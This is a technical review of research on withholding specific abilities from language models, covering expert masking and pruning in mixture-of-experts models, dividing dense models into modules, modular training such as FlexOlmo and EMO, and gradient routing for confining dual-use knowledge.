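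Always-active experts may also provide backup. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has them, blocking one routed expert lowered the share of correct facts from 85% to 82%, according to *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). In OLMoE, which has none, blocking one critical expert cut a related score by more than 30%. The two figures come from different measures, so the comparison is rough.

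Some facts depend on a few experts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that the router used more in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They excluded experts that were prominent across many questions and switched off the remaining candidates, on average about 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

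After the masking, GLM-4.5-Air got 48% of its previously correct answers wrong, and Qwen3 got 36% wrong. Masking random sets of experts of the same size made about 5% wrong. Masking the experts for a different question made about 7% wrong, so the effect was largely specific to the fact. Even so, there were only 69 of 381 questions that GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer in any language.

The method works only on questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not others. It was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because more experts can supply widely known facts. The models also began to answer correctly a few questions they had previously got wrong, more often than chance would explain, probably because the router sent those questions along a different path through the model.

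A provider would have to withhold a whole subject rather than single facts. The lists of experts for GLM-4.5-Air's 381 questions contain about 7,800 entries, more than the number of experts in the model, so many experts must appear on several lists. Masking every expert listed for a few hundred virology facts could disable a large part of the model.

### Keeping only the experts that a task uses

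The reverse test is to keep the experts that a task uses and remove all the others. Most researchers who do this want to save memory, because a computer has to store every expert. They call it expert pruning. They run sample texts from the task (calibration data) through the model, score each expert, and delete those with the lowest scores.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer, using 25 sample problems per field. Their method, EASY-EP, gives each expert the score

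I = Σ g(t) × ‖e(t)‖ × s(t), summed over all tokens t in the sample.

Here g(t) is the router's weight for the expert, and ‖e(t)‖ is the size of the expert's output. The last factor, s(t), measures how much the layer's experts together change the direction of the token's vector. An expert scores highly if its weighted output is large at tokens where this change is also large.

With half of its experts left, chosen separately for each field, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6 on eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. With a random half left, it averaged 17.4. With only a quarter left, the drop depended on the field. The score on one mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 72.8, while the score on a medical licensing exam fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

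Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, did the same for translation with gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. They ranked experts by the router weight each received during translation and kept more of them in the layers where routing differs most between languages. Translation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.942 to 0.930 when they removed half of the experts, and to 0.902 when they removed three quarters and briefly retrained the model on 10,000 examples. The pruned model also worked for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, none of which they had used to choose the experts.

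The choice of experts matters a great deal when half of them are removed, although it may matter little when only one expert in one layer is removed. In a comparison on four languages, removing a random half of the experts lowered translation quality from 0.883 to 0.377, while removing the lowest-ranked half lowered it only to 0.864. Removing the highest-ranked experts lowered quality even more than removing random ones.

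Other pruning studies found similar limits for different tasks. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) covers programming, and *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) covers biomedicine. Translation is the only case in the table where the researchers measured no other ability.

| Study | Task | Share of experts removed | Effect on the task | Effect on other abilities |
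|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | mathematics | 50% | 77.1 to 79.2 | medical exam 92.7 to 46.4; coding 63.3 to 46.1 |
| *Half the Experts, All the Code* | programming | 50% | 0.890 to 0.896 | perplexity on general chat 5.2 to 12.0 |
| *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* | biomedicine | 50–75% | little loss | general ability falls from the first cuts |
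| Martin and colleagues | translation | 50% | 0.942 to 0.930 | not measured |

### Why a sufficient subset proves little about the rest

If half of the experts suffice for mathematics, the table shows only that the other half aren't needed for mathematics. The removed experts might hold medical knowledge, copies of knowledge that the kept experts also have, or very little of use, so the table doesn't prove that they held the model's other abilities.

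There is evidence that many experts aren't needed for any subject. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that, with general calibration text, about half of the experts could be removed before scores fell below the full model's, and that the pattern was similar across subjects. In DeepSeek-R1, a single set of 128 experts per layer, chosen for all the fields together, including mathematics, medicine and finance, kept more than 90% of the full model's average score. Any field in which the model still did well therefore can't have depended solely on the discarded half.

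The amount of spare capacity varies. When Dong and colleagues used general web text to choose which half of DeepSeek-R1 to keep, that half solved none of the competition mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues pruned individual neurons in six models and kept the same set of neurons for all subjects. The models retained 90–98% of their original performance with 75% of the neurons left, but only 44–88% with 50% left.

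A decline on other subjects is also ambiguous. In the biomedical study, pruning removed general-purpose experts that biomedical text rarely activates. Removing them could make the model worse at law, say, without erasing any knowledge of law. Martin and colleagues found that heavily pruned models often failed because they produced malformed output or got stuck in endless loops, while the translations they did complete could still be good. After the researchers removed 69% of the experts, brief retraining raised translation quality from 0.859 to 0.904. If a model fails on a withheld subject for the same reason, a user who can fine-tune it might restore its performance with brief retraining.

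The mathematics model still answered 46% of the questions on the medical licensing exam correctly, even though nobody had selected its experts for medicine. Keeping only the experts for a permitted task is therefore not a dependable way to withhold the model's other abilities.

Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a provider needs. They took the 128 highest-ranked experts per layer for each of mathematics, science and coding, then removed only those unique to one field's list. Removing the science experts lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 70.9% to 59.1%, and lowered scores in the other two fields by at most 2.3 points. Removing the mathematics experts reduced mathematics scores by 9.8 points and scores elsewhere by at most 1.7. Removing the coding experts reduced coding scores by about 7 points and did not lower scores elsewhere.

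All three groups would meet the condition that switching them off harms other fields at most a third as much as their own, a much better result than Command A+'s. But they weren't compared with random groups of the same size. Every expert that two fields shared also stayed on, which protected the other fields but left much of the targeted ability in place. Without its science-only experts, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 59% on a test where guessing earns 25%.

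## Can a dense model be divided into experts after training?

A mixture-of-experts model has separate experts after training, which a provider can try switching off. A dense model has no such parts, and no marked boundaries between the neurons used for different subjects. To withhold part of one, a provider would first have to find a way to divide it, based either on how its neurons respond to text or on the weights themselves.

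### Grouping neurons that fire together

A dense model runs all its neurons for every token, but many of them contribute nothing to the output. In models that use a function called ReLU, this happens when a neuron's value is negative, because ReLU replaces it with zero. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that for 90% of inputs to a 700-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons were active.

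Their method groups neurons that tend to be active together. For each pair of neurons n and m, it computes

c(n, m) = Σ hₙ(x) hₘ(x), summed over the inputs x for which both are active,

where hₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. An algorithm then cuts each layer into groups of 32 neurons, keeping pairs with high scores together where it can. These groups are the experts. A small network, trained as a router, predicts how active each group will be for a given token, and the model runs only the groups with the highest predictions. The original weights stay as they were.

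The models kept over 95% of their original performance on tests of sentiment, logical inference and reading comprehension while using only 10–30% of their feed-forward parameters. Using a quarter of the feed-forward parameters about doubled their speed on an ordinary processor.

The router picks a new selection of experts for every input, so experts unused for one input may be needed for the next. To withhold most of the model, a provider would need one fixed selection to suffice for a whole task, which the researchers didn't test. In their smallest model, some experts were active for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%.

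The groups don't need to be meaningful. Using 20% of its neurons, the 700-million-parameter model scored 79.0 on reading comprehension when neurons were grouped by how often they were active together and 75.0 when they were grouped at random, compared with 81.3 for the whole model. So few neurons are active at once that a good router can select most of them however they are grouped. MoEfication therefore saves computation without isolating a capability. The researchers had also fine-tuned each model for a single task before dividing it, so they could not have tested whether removing one subject would leave another intact.

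### Do the groups carry functions?

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied what such groups do. They divided each T5 layer into 16 groups and tested every neuron on 576 small problems of three kinds: telling two senses of a word apart, recognising whether a factual statement is correct, and performing language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each problem, they took the 1% of neurons whose activity best predicted the right answer. They called a group a functional expert if it held significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance.

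By this standard, 21% of the groups were functional experts for factual knowledge, compared with 6% when neurons were grouped at random. For language tasks the figures were 12% and 0.7%, and for word senses 34% and 25%. The groups therefore partly reflect function. But "factual knowledge" here covers 39 kinds of relation, which is much broader than a subject such as virology. Some neurons were also good at both factual problems and language tasks.

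To test whether the model depended on the experts, the researchers added random noise to those most predictive of four language tasks. Disturbing about 3% of all the experts reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five other tasks that weren't used to choose the experts. The researchers compared this with disturbing individual neurons but not with disturbing random experts, and they didn't check whether the model kept its factual knowledge.

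They also tested Switch Transformer, a model built with experts from the start, and the result bears on whether a user could recover a withheld ability. In the last four layers, they blocked the experts associated with a task, then fine-tuned the model on that task. It averaged 72.8 over seven tasks, less than half a point below the version with all its experts. The remaining experts could evidently do the tasks after fine-tuning.

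Another way to divide a network is by the connections between its neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) treats a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. It then uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing graphs, to look for groups of neurons with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest. Trained networks were usually easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than copies with their weights randomly shuffled. The networks tested were small image classifiers, not language models. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

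Training can make the clusters more separate. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in already-trained models were highly interconnected, so they trained new models with a penalty for interaction between clusters. The resulting circuits, meaning the sets of connections that carry out a computation, were smaller and didn't overlap. But circuits that don't overlap don't necessarily handle different subjects. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, every cluster could help recognise every digit, and removing a cluster would then make the network slightly worse at all ten.

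### Splitting the weights themselves

If one neuron serves several subjects, any grouping of whole neurons will keep those subjects mixed. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices, called components:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Component c computes the dot product of v_c with a token's vector x, then adds that multiple of u_c to the output. It therefore responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. Δ is whatever the components don't capture. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so several can share the same neurons.

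A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. The original version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed to reproduce the model's output on any one input. It required too much computation for all but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, but their version could still handle only models slightly larger than those.

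Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a small but complete language model. They added the stricter condition that any combination of the components an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and the method adjusts the components to reduce that change. Without this condition, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, which would make it a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The condition is also close to what a provider wants, which is to remove the virology components without changing the model's answers about cooking.

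The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205, or 2%, mattered for each token. When the researchers kept only the components rated as mattering, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training, which corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.12 on ordinary text. That is a large reduction for a provider who wants to keep general ability intact.

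The stricter condition held only partly. The researchers measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means no change. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded components moved the predictions by 0.83, and a search 16 times as long moved them by 40. This test is harsher than normal use, because a provider wouldn't choose components to cause damage, but the components rated as unneeded clearly do affect the predictions.

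One of their case studies shows that a reduced model can be a poor guide to the full one, because it can do without components that the full model depends on. The full model gave the correct closing bracket in an expression a probability of 0.547, and removing five components from one attention layer lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers first reduced the model to the components selected for this prediction, removing the same five left the probability near 1.

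The components also tend to perform narrow operations, such as tracking an open bracket. To test editing, the researchers altered one component so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small add-on trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

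Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to larger models. They tied each component to a recognisable feature of the model's internal vectors, and trained the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the output of the whole model. This let them decompose a single attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The largest model they decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, from 2019.

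They then deleted the components with the most influence on a set of target features and compared the change in those features with the change in all others. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the target as with random deletions when the target was a single feature, and 11.1 times when it was a set of features. Deleting components found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues was no more selective than deleting random ones. Even so, the target features changed only about a twentieth as much as the others. This is progress on selectivity for features within one matrix, not for a subject that a user might ask about. Both teams measured only the immediate effects of an edit, so their results don't show how quickly fine-tuning would undo it.

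### Finding where a model stores a fact

A provider might not need to divide the whole model if it could find the neurons that hold the knowledge it wants to withhold. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in 20 open models. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of 525 Wikipedia topics, mostly particular people, places and events. For each topic, they found the neurons whose activity differed most between its questions and unrelated ones, and masked between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer after the first five. Their specialisation score is

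S = |G − C| / A,

where G is the accuracy on unrelated questions after masking, C is the accuracy on the topic's own questions after masking, and A is the accuracy before masking. They averaged it over five masking levels. A score of zero means that masking harmed both kinds of question equally.

Scores rose with model size. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score was 0.019 for the model with half a billion parameters and 0.184 for the one with 14 billion. The larger model answered 82% of the questions correctly before masking, so its score corresponds to an average gap of about 15 percentage points. Across the 20 models, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.92. If this trend continues, knowledge may be easier to separate in larger models.

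There are several reasons for caution:

- The researchers used the same questions to choose the neurons and to measure the effect, which probably makes the neurons look more specialised than they are.
- A model that knows little about a topic also has little to lose, so some correlation between score and accuracy would appear anyway.
- Masking a tenth of the neurons in most layers is a lot to give up for one historical figure.
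- In the two models where the researchers compared well-known and obscure topics, the obscure ones had lower scores. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is presumably rare in training text, so it may be among the hardest knowledge to isolate.

The results of such a search can't be checked in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where a fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting facts in known places. They continued training two dense models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own 5%, chosen at random, of most of the model's weights. Ordinary text could update all of them.

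The researchers then applied three post-hoc unlearning methods, two of which try to target the relevant parts of the model. They scored each method by the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen weight from the relevant parts more than one from elsewhere, so changing weights at random would score 0.5. They calculated the score in several ways and kept the most favourable result. When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, the best method scored 0.515, although the model seemed, from its answers, to have forgotten most of them.

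A simple method that was given the location of the facts scored 0.915. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details, the models treated with this method also leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best ordinary method resisted this attack equally well. Knowing the location can therefore make removal last longer, but it isn't always necessary.

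The planted weights were scattered at random through the model, which makes the test harder because a method that selects whole layers or groups of neurons could never match them closely. Knowledge from ordinary training may be less scattered, or it may have no definite location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in dense models may not be very localised, and suggest that developers confine sensitive material to particular parameters or modules during training.

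## Can a model be trained so that a few of its experts work alone?

Dividing a model after training produces groups of neurons or experts that match subjects only loosely, so several research teams have tried to create the divisions during training. Some teams choose the domains in advance, train an expert on each domain's data, and then join the experts into one model. Others train a single model on all the data, with a rule that pushes related texts towards the same experts.

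### Joining experts that learned from separate data

*DEMix Layers* labeled each training text by domain and used the label, rather than a learned router, to choose which expert processed the text. The finished model could mix several experts for a text that didn't fit any one domain.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made several copies of one dense model and trained each separately on a different field, such as code or mathematics. They then turned each copy's feed-forward blocks into experts in a new MoE model and averaged the copies' remaining parameters, such as those in the attention layers. A final round of training taught the new model which tokens to send to which expert.

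Many other methods combine separately trained experts. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* describes a survey of 29 of them. One hoped-for benefit is that a developer who finds that an expert was trained on personal or copyrighted data could remove it without retraining the rest.

The last step of Branch-Train-MiX interferes with this. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) points out that this step trains the whole model on the combined data of all the domains. Some of what the model learns about a domain can then end up in the attention parameters or in other domains' experts, which remain when a provider removes that domain's expert.

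FlexOlmo, a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), needs no joint training. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals that can't hand over their data but could share a module trained on it. It starts from a public dense model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both copies of the public model's feed-forward block. The owner keeps one copy and the shared parameters fixed, and trains the other copy on its own data. Every owner's expert learns to work with the same fixed model, and so indirectly with the other owners' experts. A four-expert version averaged 46.7 on a range of tests with this kind of training and 38.8 without it.

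The owners also build the router separately, since each row of its matrix produces the score of one expert. Each owner starts its row as the average of vectors that represent its documents, then trains the row together with the expert. To join the modules, a developer stacks the rows. But each row has only ever competed with the public expert's row, so two owners' experts might both score highly for the same token. Shi and colleagues therefore give each owner's expert a negative constant bᵢ, and the router prefers the expert to the public one only if

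rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x,

where x is the token's vector and rᵢ and r_pub are the two experts' rows. An owner's expert therefore has to beat the public expert by a margin.

### What a data owner can withdraw

A provider can withdraw a dataset from FlexOlmo by removing the expert trained on it and that expert's row of the router. This removes all of the dataset's influence, because no other part of the model has learned from it. The provider can also leave the expert out for some users and keep it for others. An optional final step weakens the guarantee of complete removal slightly, because it tunes the whole router on public texts that providers pick for their resemblance to the private ones.

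Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven sets of text that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model has 37 billion parameters and runs four of its eight experts for each token.

| Test | Public model | Expert for that domain, alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
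| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all test groups | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo scored 10% higher than the best earlier method of combining the same kind of experts. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the average score in their main results rises by only 24%.

The public model's score in a domain roughly indicates how well the model would perform for a user without that domain's expert. The public model can barely do mathematics or write code, so withholding those experts might make a large difference. But it wrote news almost as well as the news expert did, even though Shi and colleagues had filtered news articles out of its training text. When they removed the news expert from the finished model, news writing got worse and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.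 A user without that expert could still get good news articles, because the guarantee covers only the withdrawn texts, not the skill of writing news.

They report no such removal test for mathematics or code, where the other experts might make up for some of the lost performance. For example, the expert for educational texts scored 13.6 on mathematics when working alone.

Sharing an expert can also reveal some of its owner's data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and had it continue each one ten times. The model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word when it included the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

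### Why later training changes the shared parameters

After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on example answers and often then use reinforcement learning, which in this case rewards answers that a program can check. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that FlexOlmo's recipe failed for these later stages. With the shared parameters frozen, reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress, and an expert for tool use scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. When they also let training adjust the embeddings and the output layer, the expert scored 46.4. They suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward blocks can hold, while later training changes behaviour that also depends on attention and on new special tokens.

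The BAR method unfreezes the shared parameters in stages. Further pretraining on a domain's texts changes none of them, fine-tuning changes the embeddings and the output layer, and reinforcement learning changes all of them. Each expert therefore has its own version of the shared parameters. BAR averages these versions when it combines the experts, then trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

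With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the joined model averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests. The model it started from averaged 31.3, a Branch-Train-MiX version 46.7, and a dense model retrained on everything 50.5. Developers can also upgrade one expert at a time. Replacing the code expert with a better-trained one raised coding scores by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than 2 points.

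A provider that uses BAR and wants to withhold experts loses FlexOlmo's guarantee that deleting an expert removes everything the model learned from that expert's data. Reinforcement learning on code changes the attention parameters, and averaging blends those changes into the part of the model that every user reaches, so they remain after the code expert is deleted. When Morrison and colleagues added the experts one at a time, adding the code expert raised the coding score from 20.2 to 48.1. However, the model that scored 20.2 didn't include the code expert's changes to attention, so masking that expert in the finished model could leave more coding ability than 20.2 suggests.

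The finished model also needs most of its experts at once. It scored 56.2 on mathematics with all five active for every token (the four new ones and a frozen copy of the original feed-forward blocks), 55.1 with the router's top four, and 19.5 with the top three.

### The cost of choosing domains in advance

Experts trained apart can't learn from one another's data. In the four-expert comparison, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary MoE model trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5 but used twice as much computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3. So joint training makes better use of a given amount of text, but not clearly of a given amount of computation.

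People also have to sort the training texts into domains, and many texts fit more than one. A paper on how a virus spreads through a city could count as biology, medicine or statistics. In Ai2's summary of EMO, Wang and colleagues add that fixing the domains in advance also fixes the model's structure. If users later bring a new kind of task, it may be unclear which experts they need.

### Letting the groups form by themselves

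ModuleFormer, from 2023, was an early attempt to train an MoE model without labelled domains so that its experts could be used in small groups. Its training objective rewards a close statistical link between tokens and experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the model did no better than a standard MoE model, and it became much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

Their own model, EMO, relies on the fact that a document is usually about one subject. During training, each document gets a pool of experts, and all of its tokens must choose from that pool. The router first calculates every token's probabilities for all the experts as usual. It then averages these over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool:

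D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σ p(t), summed over all T tokens in the document,

where p(t) is the list of probabilities for token t. The software sets the probabilities of all experts outside D to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Each token then goes to its highest-ranked experts within the pool.

In the following example there are four experts, a pool of two, and a document of three tokens that each use one expert.

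| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The third token would normally go to expert 3, but only experts in the pool are available. Its probabilities become 0.33 for expert 1 and 0.67 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. If that token is a common word such as "the", expert 2 now trains on it. Over many documents, the experts that serve a subject should learn to handle everything in texts on that subject, including the ordinary words that a standard model would send to other experts. This is probably why they can later work alone.

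The size of the pool, d, determines how strict the rule is. If d equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary MoE model. If d equals the number of experts that each token uses, every token in a document goes to the same experts. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed pool of 32, but the model did poorly with other numbers of experts. In a small trial, it scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6 with all of them. They therefore draw d at random for each document, between 8 and the full number of selectable experts. In the same trial, this raised the scores to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of them.

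They also had to change the penalty for uneven use of experts, which is

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all n selectable experts,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The penalty is high when the experts that receive many tokens also have high probabilities, so training reduces it by spreading tokens out. If developers calculate it over just a few documents at a time, as they often do, it works against the pools. Wang and colleagues instead measure fᵢ over the much larger set of documents that all the processors handle at the same time. Documents on different subjects can then balance one another, with each still using a narrow pool. Training was unstable without this change.

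### How well EMO's subsets work

Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter EMO on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase, and trained a standard MoE model of the same design on the same data. With all experts available, EMO scores slightly lower than the standard model on four of the five groups of tests, though they conclude that the two perform equally well.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
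|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO's advantage over a standard model appears when most of the experts are removed. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by the average probability the router gave them on sample questions, kept the top ones in every layer, and tested the model on other questions in that area. EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts kept and 3 points with 12.5%, while the standard model's fell by about 10 and 15. A standard model that starts at 42.4 on MMLU and drops 15 points scores about 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

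The choice of experts mattered, since random subsets soon did no better than guessing as they got smaller. But a provider would need little data to choose well, because one sample question with a few worked examples was enough. The pruning method EASY-EP worked about as well as the simple ranking.

Developers may be able to get some of this benefit without training a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had finished its main training and used the document pools only for the last 50 billion tokens, about 5% of the total. The table compares this model's MMLU scores with EMO's.

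| Experts kept in each layer | Pools throughout training | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With the late change, the model lost 3.5 points when using a quarter of its experts, compared with 10 for the standard model. These are small models with modest scores, so a much larger and more capable model might lose more.

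### Do EMO's subsets lose the other subjects?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider could switch off EMO's experts for gambling or adult content in an application for children, or make biomedical experts available only in some circumstances. They didn't test this. They scored each subset of experts only on the subject it was chosen for, and their released evaluation scripts do the same. No result shows whether the experts kept for chemistry can also answer questions on history, or whether removing the biomedical experts would reduce performance only in biomedicine. EMO therefore meets the requirement that the kept experts suffice for a permitted task, but it is unknown how selective they are or how easily a user could recover a withheld subject.

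Some indirect evidence suggests that abilities are more separate in EMO than in a standard model. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's matched types of word, such as prepositions. They also measured how similar expert use was between web pages on 24 topics, with 1 meaning the same pattern. Most pairs of topics scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in its later layers.

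Small EMO subsets chosen for MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category did worse than small models trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models on average across the specific subjects. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, and they left the category out of their averages. The result suggests that a small subset can't do everything, but it doesn't show which subjects the subset has lost.

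Several features of the design make a clean separation less likely:

- The random pool sizes average about 67 experts, so the tokens of a typical training document could choose from more than half of them.
- The attention parameters and the always-active expert learn from every document.
- Related subjects use similar experts, which helps a health application but makes it harder to withhold virology from a user who is allowed to study medicine.
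- The early layers show little division by subject.

A provider would also usually want to withhold one subject and keep all the others, which is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues tested. If each of 16 subjects has a list of its top quarter of the experts, each expert appears on four lists on average. Removing every expert on one list would therefore take experts away from many permitted subjects. The remaining experts might make up for the loss, but they might do so in the withheld subject too.

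### Switching off experts with assigned roles

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tested what a model loses when one of its specialised experts is missing. They gave each layer four experts, modelled on networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each expert is a copy of the whole layer, including its attention parameters, and the router sends each token to one expert.

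To start the specialisation, the researchers collected about 3,000 problems with step-by-step answers and had a language model label each sentence with the expert that should process it. They trained the experts according to these labels, then trained the router to choose experts in a similar way. Finally, they trained the entire model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts largely kept their roles, so a small amount of labelled data can have a lasting influence on how a model divides its work.

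Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. Some groups of questions in MMLU depended mainly on one expert, but on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, several experts contributed to the same tasks. Removing the language expert reduced scores on every test, as expected, since all the other abilities need language.

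These experts are selective in a way that no one has shown for EMO's experts, but their roles are much broader than the subjects a provider might withhold. Without the logic expert, the model would reason badly even about permitted subjects. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose using the same method to divide a model by technical field, but they haven't tried it. Their largest model also started from one with only 3 billion parameters. They trained other versions whose experts shared attention parameters, as in most MoE models. At some sizes, those versions specialised less clearly, which suggests that a provider may have to divide more than the model's feed-forward blocks.

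## Can a dual-use capability be confined to its own module during training?

EMO's shared parameters still learn from every document, including those on virology. Gradient routing addresses this by controlling which parameters each document can change.

### How gradient routing works

A model learns from a text in two stages. In the forward pass, it uses its current parameters to predict each token. In the backward pass, the training software calculates each parameter's gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

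Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, altered the backward pass. The software works from the network's output back towards its input, so the gradient at any point v depends on the gradients at the points u that v feeds into. They multiply each contribution by a weight α, which they choose according to the text:

g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over all points u that v feeds into.

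The last factor is how much u changes when v changes slightly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no gradient passes back through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the model can use everything it has learned about English and biology to predict a virology text, while training on that text updates only the neurons reserved for virology.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some of the layers. They then train the model from scratch, but reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers on selected tokens from the unwanted subject. Finally, they delete the new neurons and fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

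The researchers tried a version of this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general web text (1.94 nats) than on biology texts released with WMDP (1.69 nats). They then fine-tuned the model on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 nats above it on web text. The lasting effect was selective but small, since a rise of 0.18 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a sixth.

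### Absorption

Data filtering removes only the texts that someone has identified as hazardous, and a filter that catches nearly all hazardous texts also discards a lot of harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant texts, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

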